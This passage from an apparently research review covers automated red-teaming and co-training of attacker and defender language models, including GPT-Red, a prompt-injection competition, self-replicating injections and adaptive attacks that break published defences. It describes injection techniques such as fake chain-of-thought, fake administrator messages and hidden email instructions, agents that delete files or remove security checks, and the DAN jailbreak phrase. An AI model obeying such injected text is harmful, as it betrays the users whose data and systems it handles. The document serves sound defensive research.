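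Paulus and colleagues prove that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but only for tabular policies, which store a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. Changing a tabular policy's response to one prompt doesn't affect the others, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to resist one attack can change its response to another. The defender in the equilibrium also knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the actual defender sees only the attacker's rewritten version and has to guess both.

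Shared weights can cause a defender to forget how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this forgetting as one of two main reasons co-training falls short of the ideal equilibrium, the other being that attackers settle on a few methods. The paper measures forgetting by replaying attacks that worked at an earlier stage and checking whether their average success rate has risen since.

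Their remedy resembles the way a league keeps its old players. The system stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into the defender's later training. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of success is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new entry with one success starts at 2/3, and two failures would lower it to 2/5. The system shrinks both counts at the start of every round, because results against an older defender are weaker evidence about the current one. It usually replays the attacks that look most dangerous, but it sometimes retries those with little recent evidence, in case the defender has become vulnerable to them again.

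## What changes when the attacker faces a population of defenders?

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO each pit one attacker against one defender, so either side can do well by learning its one opponent's quirks. Researchers built leagues to prevent this in games. Two projects have tried something similar with language models: a small academic experiment in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-Red in 2026, which used far more computing power.

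### Red-teaming as a game between populations

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats red-teaming as a zero-sum game and looks for an approximate equilibrium with a version of PSRO. The method keeps a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all built from an open 3-billion-parameter model. Each pass trains a new attacker against defenders drawn from the current equilibrium mixture, trains a new defender against attackers drawn the same way, and adds both to their populations.

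Each conversation lasts three rounds. The first opens with a prompt from an existing dataset, and the attacker writes the messages for the other two. A judge model gives each exchange a toxicity score, which is positive if the defender's reply is harmful. The attacker's reward is this score plus a diversity bonus, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

Ma and colleagues measure exploitability by adding up how much each side could gain by switching to its best response. This total fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 passes. The table shows how often the defender's replies were harmful before and after training.

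| Source of the attack | Original defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompts from the dataset | 52% | 1% |
| Original attacker | 40% | Close to 0% |
| Final attacker | 70% | About 10% |

The opening prompts were also used in training, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about new prompts. The 10% figure comes from the final attacker, which is a harder test.

The researchers also trained models against a single fixed opponent, and these models did much worse against opponents from the population. A defender trained this way held its fixed opponent to an average toxicity of −9.65, but an attacker from the population raised the average to +7.43. An attacker trained this way reached +10.02 against its fixed defender but only −6.90 against a defender from the population.

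One judge model supplied both the rewards and the scores for all these results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Ma and colleagues also report more varied attacks than in single-opponent training, but they measured variety by how many word sequences the attacks shared, so an old attack in new wording would count as variety.

The argument that red-teaming has the spinning-top shape found in other games is based on the variance of the payoffs, which first rose and then fell during training. This is indirect evidence at best, because variance does not measure how many cycles there are.

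### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how, by December 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning to automate red-teaming of its web-browsing agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI still thought some prompt injection attacks would probably persist. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the approach to many tasks and many defenders.

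GPT-Red works under a threat model, a set of rules about what an attacker can see and do. It may change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but the defender's replies often include the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text, which makes the access more like that of the Go attackers.

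OpenAI adapts most of the training tasks from ones it already uses to train its models. It interrupts a task partway through and lets the attacker edit what the defender is about to read. The tasks include web research, email, calendars and programming. In some of them the attack has to be an image, and GPT-Red once produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. Other tasks involve jailbreaks or direct prompt injections. For direct prompt injections, a program can often check whether the defender broke a rule.

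GPT-Red revises its drafts after seeing how the defender responds. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries. It broke more test cases when it learned from each attempt before making the next than when it made them independently, especially with many queries. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one task, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values.

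### A training iteration

Each iteration of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, including its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. Give the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. Discard the drafts.
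4. Check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Calculate the rewards.
7. Update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

For indirect prompt injections, the attacker earns its reward by achieving its goal within the rules. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task, so the two rewards are not exact opposites. A defender that abandons its task whenever it suspects an attack stops the attacker but earns no reward, which discourages over-refusal.

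For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters block shortcuts. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation of it. The other rejects conversations no real user would plausibly have.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its opponents included GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. Its training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented training run for language model safety. They mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve general skills such as following instructions, whereas RL-Hammer's training let the attacker lose its other skills.

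### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues added more defenders, particularly ones very robust to different types of attack, the attacker learned to probe each defender for its own weakness.

Suppose there are three defenders. Each has one weakness that the others mostly lack, and one general attack works moderately well on all of them.

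| Attacker's method | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the general attack | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always use the attack that suits A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Test the defender, then use the attack that suits it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An attacker that faces only A does best by repeating one specialised attack. Against all three defenders, that attack does worse than the general one, and testing first does better than either. GPT-Red can use the strategy in the last row because it can query the defender. If the general attack worked 95% of the time on every defender, the attacker would have no reason to learn anything else. A population of weak or similar defenders may therefore add little variety to its attacks.

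To test whether the attacker had specialised, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets.

Poor transfer alone is unremarkable. RL-Hammer's attacker, trained against GPT-4o, almost never succeeded against GPT-5. The new result here is that a single attacker found attacks suited to different defenders. Some of the failures to transfer may be chance, because an attack that works once can fail the next time on the same model. Some defenders are also harder to attack than others. Training a matching attacker against one defender would strengthen the test by showing how much of the variety came from the population.

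Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the attacker forgot old skills as it learned new ones. They saved copies of an attacker and a defender at several points in a training run, then tried the attackers on earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were better against nearly all defenders, including the early ones. In StarCraft, by contrast, an agent trained only by self-play lost more than half its games to at least one of its own earlier versions.

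The test covered only one type of task, in which the attacker tries to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. In these runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers without updating the defender. They report, without showing the data, that these attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained against and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

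### How attacks transfer between models

A public competition in 2025 provides better data on how much defenders differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan ran the competition with government institutes and several AI companies, including OpenAI, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

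Each scenario gave the agent a user's task and the attacker a place to insert text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and in most scenarios it also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and then leave it out of the summary for the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

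The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. But at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Competitors also found general attacks. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. All 63 versions came from one person.

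This pattern looks more like a ranking of models by robustness than a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If a population consisted of one very robust model and several weaker ones, an attacker could concentrate on the robust model and expect many of the attacks that beat it to work on the rest. A population rewards varied attacks only if its defenders have different strengths, as the defenders that Wallace and colleagues recommend do. Transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because competitors could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

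### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition and gave GPT-Red the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

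Part of the gap comes from being able to test drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. The human figure probably understates what people can do, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models, and competitors could switch to an easier target at any time. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

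The value of training was clearer on hard problems. OpenAI asked GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, and both models carried lessons from one scenario to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

For a test outside a simulation, OpenAI chose a vending machine in its own office. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs the machine, which involves talking to customers in the chat program Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

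- It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed.
- It had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The attack used false information to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, although few attackers would have such an accurate copy of their target. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

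### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, its next model. The company had used less capable predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement. The table lists the main results.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
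| Human attacks from the competition | None succeed, after correction of one judging error |
| GPT-Red's strongest indirect injections, and types of task left out of training | The model resists from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | The model resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% |

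A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The defender treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning and acts on it. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack on its own, but people found it too. The attack had the highest success rate, 4.3% of attempts, among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the competition.

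The improvement on these attacks is very large, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that exposure. The third row is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left whole areas, such as agentic coding, out of the training. GPT-5.6 improved on all these tests but still failed fairly often on some of them, though Wallace and colleagues point out that grading errors and ambiguous tasks can make a perfect score impossible. OpenAI also reports that, in its tests, GPT-5.6 did not become less capable or start refusing legitimate requests.

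The Go experiments suggest also testing a patched defender against a retrained attacker, because attackers retrained against the patched versions of KataGo beat them. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. In the test behind the 4% figure, GPT-Red could revise each attack after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, but OpenAI does not report retraining it against GPT-5.6 first.

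*Climbing the Hill* trained attackers against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and showed that a newly trained attacker can still find many weaknesses in some models of this family. Its success rates do not contradict OpenAI's figures, because they count cases broken within ten tries and come from a different set of tasks.

Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, so most of the evidence concerns prompt injections delivered in a single piece of text. Their tests also leave out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, which should make real attacks harder.

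OpenAI trained both the attacker and the defender, built most of the tests and judged the results. It keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiments or checking whether GPT-Red misses some kinds of attack.

### Self-replicating prompt injections

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated red-teaming had found prompt injections that copy themselves. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, OpenAI published the finding on a new website for reports of misbehaviour by its models, and the site opened with nine incidents.

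In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant, and hidden text in the email tells the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The reply then contains the same hidden text, which could affect the next agent that reads it. OpenAI compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

Other attacks did more damage. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes a fake system warning that led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In another case, an agent removed a security check from a program's build script. These were all simulations, and the published examples show one agent reproducing an attack, not a chain of agents passing it on.

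GPT-Red did not find every example. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that a GPT-Red-style model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, against a defender also based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the most complicated attack, which led an agent through a series of Slack messages. The vulnerable model in that case was also GPT-5.5. A capable general model with good tools can therefore find some new attacks without GPT-Red's special training.

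OpenAI says it published the finding because the type of attack is new, but the general idea is older. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 research on worms that spread through networks of AI agents. OpenAI's researchers had also asked for self-replication by requiring each injection to make the defender repeat it where others could read it, and the attackers worked out how to do this. A larger population of defenders can push an attacker towards new methods, but the kinds of harm it looks for still depend on the goals it receives. OpenAI has now made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals and expects its future models to resist such attacks better.

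## Do adapting attackers find failures that static attack sets miss?

GPT-5.6 withstood every human attack from the 2025 competition, but GPT-Red still succeeded in a small share of attempts (under 4%) by writing new ones. The human attacks were a static attack set, a fixed collection that does not react to the defender. Testing on such a set can hide a weakness even when the set includes attacks that exploit it, for example if those attacks make up only a small share of the set.

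| Technique | Share of the test set | Attacks the model resists | Contribution to the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 0.90% |
| B | 9% | 98% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.40% |

The overall attack success rate is 1.48%, but an attacker who uses only technique C succeeds 40% of the time. The average is also a poor guide for developers, because halving the success rate of technique A, which already fails 99 times in 100, would lower the average more (to 1.03%) than eliminating technique C would (to 1.08%).

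Damianakis and Psounis put the problem more generally. Let R_c be the share of cases in which a model survives a best-effort attacker who can use only techniques of class c. If S is the set of classes in a test and C is the set of all classes, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

The two sides are equal only if the test includes the weakest class. In the example, a test without technique C would put the model's worst-case survival at 98%, when the true figure is 60%. An adaptive attacker can also miss the weakest class. In tests by Google DeepMind that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. It survived in only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, which exploits the conversation format to disguise where text comes from.

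Claims about adaptive attacks often run together three separate comparisons:

- Attacks from a static set against attacks that someone revises for the particular defender. Many studies show that revised attacks find more failures.
- Attackers that only search against attackers that researchers have trained beforehand. The results are mixed.
- Defenders trained on fixed attacks, or against a frozen attacker, compared with defenders whose attacker keeps learning. Only a few studies test this, and they come from developers of co-training methods.

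### Static sets against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on static attacks or on general methods that weren't tailored to the defence. The new attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. Some were trained by reinforcement learning, and others used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

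| Defence | How it works | Attack method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
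| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Search | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a dummy task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
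| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

The MELON result shows how knowledge of a defence can help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the text it read probably caused them. Even without information about the second run, the search found attacks that happened to work only in the first. With that information, the attacker wrote injections that told the agent to behave harmlessly when summarising, and success rose from 76% to 95%.

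The researchers tested the defences in different ways, so the table does not rank them. They gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, not how much effort an attack would take. Attackers facing the detectors saw a confidence score that a real attacker might not get. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively broke every one.

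In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they examined, with success rates above 50%.

Adaptive attackers usually get more tries than static ones, so some of their advantage comes from persistence. Wallace and colleagues controlled for this in the test that gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries, and it still did better when it could learn from each response. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li gave language-model attackers up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. In the first round, before the attacker had seen any response, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. This figure is probably low partly because the researchers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several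 rounds.

### The Gemini experiments

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of the same attacks. In their main test of defences, an attacker shares a calendar event containing hidden instructions to copy the user's passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. The user then asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise the event. An attack counts as effective only if a single attack text works across many conversations that the attacker has not seen.

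The researchers used three automated attack methods. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for random-looking strings that make an attack more likely to succeed. The researchers first developed attacks against Gemini without a defence and tested them against each of eight defences. They then developed new, adaptive attacks with each defence already in place. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack method and defence, the adaptive attacks did at least as well as those developed without the defence.

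In the other eight, the adaptive attack did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy for the attacker to learn from, without removing the underlying weakness. A low success rate for an adaptive attack can therefore reflect a poor search rather than a strong defence. They recommend testing with both adaptive attacks and attacks developed on an undefended model, because the latter can reveal weaknesses that the adaptive search missed.

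Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks produced with these methods. A static set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and only 18% against Gemini 2.5. Next, the researchers ran the attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each method obtained the passport number.

| Scenario | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
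|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six results fell from 89% to 42%, so the training made the model more robust, but by much less than the static set suggested. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the 18% figure covers five tools and three kinds of private data. TAP still nearly always worked in the calendar scenario, whose tool Google had left out of the training data. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The choice of adaptive attack also mattered a great deal, since a team that had tried only Beam Search would have found the new model almost invulnerable.

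One simple defence held up fairly well against the adaptive TAP attack. In the calendar scenario, a warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, limited the attack's success rate to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% with Gemini 2.5. But the warning suits this narrow test. It could interfere when a user wants the agent to share something private, and the researchers doubt that it would work as well against more complicated attacks.

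Like Gemini's training, KataGo's patches stopped the attackers whose games the developer had used, but not retrained attackers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic also reports in the card that, during training, early versions of the model learned to recognise injections in tool results but became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted into the conversation. A static set made up only of tool results would have missed this weakness.

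### Search against trained attackers

Damianakis and Psounis compared searching and trained attackers on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the defender. They set the number of attempts so that most attackers used about the same computing power in total, counting any earlier training. They counted a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Attempts per scenario | All scenarios broken | Broken without the hardest group |
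|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | No | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AUTOPI, trying every listed technique | No | Up to 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the fixed attack | No | Up to 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| AutoDojo | No | About 100 | Not tested | 62.2% |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% |

AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise attacks for the target. It does not support the hardest group of scenarios, and it used about three times its share of computing power. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies beforehand, in this case by attacking Qwen itself on AgentDojo.

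The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* did best by a wide margin, breaking 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the fixed attack that AUTOPI starts from. It generated all its attacks before the test began, without seeing any of Qwen's responses, so they were technically a static set, though one newly written for these scenarios. The poor results of many static sets may therefore be due as much to old or generic attacks as to the lack of adaptation. But the attacker had learned to write good attacks by adapting to other defenders during training.

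Training did not guarantee an advantage, since AUTOPI's rewriting strategy beat PIMiner. But rewriting did much worse when it started from an unsuitable attack. On 41 scenarios released from the 2025 competition, AgentDojo's fixed attack broke none, and rewriting that attack broke 11. Trying every listed technique broke 14, close to PIMiner's 16 and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's 15. Of the 21 scenarios PIMiner had not seen while building its library, AUTOPI broke 10, PIMiner 9 and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker 8.

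The attackers also differ in how much compute they use. AUTOPI uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, and PIMiner uses about 14.5. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker uses 1.8, or at least 4.7 when its training is included. That training took an estimated 78 GPU-hours, which is a lower bound because the released attacker trained partly against paid commercial models. Reusing a trained attacker lowers its total compute per attempt, as long as it still works on new defenders.

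None of the attackers did well against Claude Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's fixed attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios, the two trained attackers broke 5 each, and AUTOPI broke 6. Of the 57 scenarios AutoDojo could run, it broke 4 and AUTOPI broke 6. AUTOPI's lead is only one or two scenarios, which is too few to rank the attackers. Hundreds of adaptive attempts also broke only two more scenarios than the fixed attack did. As with league exploiters that stop winning, it is unclear whether Haiku is robust or the attackers are too weak.

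These attackers differ in more than training. For example, AUTOPI writes its attacks with a 35-billion-parameter model, while the *Climbing the Hill* attacker has only 4 billion parameters. OpenAI's data-theft test isolates the effect of training better, because GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and both used the same tools. GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 only on the harder scenarios, so training may matter most where search alone rarely succeeds. That would also fit the results for AutoInject, which clearly outperformed an evolutionary search against GPT-5 nano but not against small open models.

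### Defenders trained against a learning attacker

A stronger attacker finds more failures, but developers also want to know whether training against it produces a stronger defender. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B on static attacks and another with Self-RedTeam, in which the same model learns to attack and defend. They tested each method with and without extra fine-tuning meant to preserve the model's conversational ability. The table shows attack success rates on four static test sets, which have one fixed prompt per case. It also shows the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that includes prompts telling the model it can "do anything now".

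| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Static attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Static attacks and fine-tuning | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam and fine-tuning | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

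With fine-tuning, co-training improved safety by a further 17% on average across the benchmarks, but made almost no difference on DAN. Without fine-tuning, co-training had a clear advantage on all four sets. The defender trained only on static attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe during training but did worse on outside tests, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

Some of the advantage may have other causes. Self-RedTeam added about 50% more training examples, and without fine-tuning it took 44% to 48% longer to train. It also left the model slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. More importantly, this comparison measures robustness with static benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, including PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the defender's replies. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% against the original model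 to 10.8% against the Self-RedTeam version. But the main results for these attacks leave out the defender trained on static attacks, so they do not show whether co-training protects better than static training against an adaptive attacker.

Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of training a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. In the first, the attacker was a frozen language model instructed to write attacks. In the second, the frozen attacker could also test drafts on the defender and revise them. In the third, the attacker learned along with the defender. They measured average resistance to direct prompt injections held out of training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and finished the most robust.

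This result supports co-training but does not show why it helped. Neither frozen attacker had any special training, so the learning attacker may have produced a better defender simply by becoming more skilled. Comparing it with an attacker that was trained and then frozen would separate the benefit of skill from that of continued adaptation. The tests may also favour co-training. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in five of the six direct-injection benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues describe, and those attacks should be more familiar to a defender trained against a similar attacker. The sixth benchmark, TensorTrust, comes from outside OpenAI.

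The AdvGame experiments came closer to isolating the effect of a learning attacker. Training against one roughly halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the final defender but made little difference on HarmBench. Both tests were also static, so a more convincing experiment would train a new attacker against each finished defender, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

### What static sets do well

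Static sets take much less compute to run. AUTOPI's trial of every listed technique on AgentDojo took about 305,000 agent runs and 96 GPU-hours, while trying one fixed attack on each scenario takes 949 runs. Static tests are also easier to repeat. If two models are tested on identical prompts, differences between their results cannot come from a luckier attack search against one of them, although they can still come from the judge.

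This makes static sets useful for catching regressions, meaning old weaknesses that return after an update. Co-trained defenders can forget how to resist earlier attacks, and rerunning those attacks is the simplest way to check. Failing a known attack is good evidence of a weakness, but resisting one is much less informative, particularly if the developer has trained on similar attacks.

A varied static set may also prepare a model for attacks outside the set. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) breaks jailbreaks down into a dictionary of component skills. Damianakis and Psounis cite its finding that models resist unseen jailbreaks better when their training examples cover more of these skills, even with the same number of examples. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine known skills, a static set that covers those skills could remain useful for longer than a list of popular prompts.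 However, the finding concerns training, and a set that helps a model learn may not give a good estimate of what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

A better-designed static set can fix part of the problem in the opening example. With 1,000 test cases, the original set would contain only ten attacks using technique C, too few to measure its success rate well. A set with equal numbers of all three techniques would give an average success rate of about 14%, and reporting results separately for each technique would make C's 40% rate visible. This works only for techniques the test's designers already know.

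## What happens when the attacker settles on a few kinds of attack?

A trained attacker can find techniques that the designers of a static set of attacks don't know. But its reward usually depends only on whether each attack succeeds, so it tends to find a few methods that work and repeat them. This limits what a defender can learn from its attacks.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

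Suppose an attacker uses strategy A for 70% of its attacks and strategy B for the other 30%. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The average reward is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

GRPO compares each attack's reward with the average. A earns 0.06 more than the average and B earns 0.14 less, so the updates tend to make A more likely and B less likely, even though B works in two attempts out of five.

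The effect compounds with each training step. In a simplified model, each step multiplies a strategy's probability by e raised to the power of its success rate, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Because A's success rate is 0.2 higher than B's, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, at every step.

| Steps | Share of attacks using B | Overall success rate | Successful A attacks per 1,000 attempts | Successful B attacks per 1,000 attempts |
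|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 54% | 420 | 120 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 59% | 567 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 60% | 595 | 3 |

The attacker's success rate rises by six percentage points, and it almost stops using B, one of its two strategies. A developer who trains a defender on the successful attacks gets more examples than before, but almost none of them show B.

Even if B worked as well as A, it could become rare by chance, and the reward would do nothing to bring it back. Bullwinkel and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their own attackers came to use a narrower range of attacks. The reward favours whichever framing reliably works and adds nothing for trying a different one.

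### Narrowing, cycling and overfitting

Narrowing is easy to confuse with two other failures, cycling and overfitting.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence from games | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The attacker uses fewer and fewer strategies | TStarBot-X's first leagues settled on one of two early attacks | Several studies have measured or observed it |
| Cycling | The two sides return to old strategies because each has forgotten how to handle them | StarCraft agents trained by self-play lost to their own earlier versions | Defenders forget old attacks, but a full cycle has not been clearly shown |
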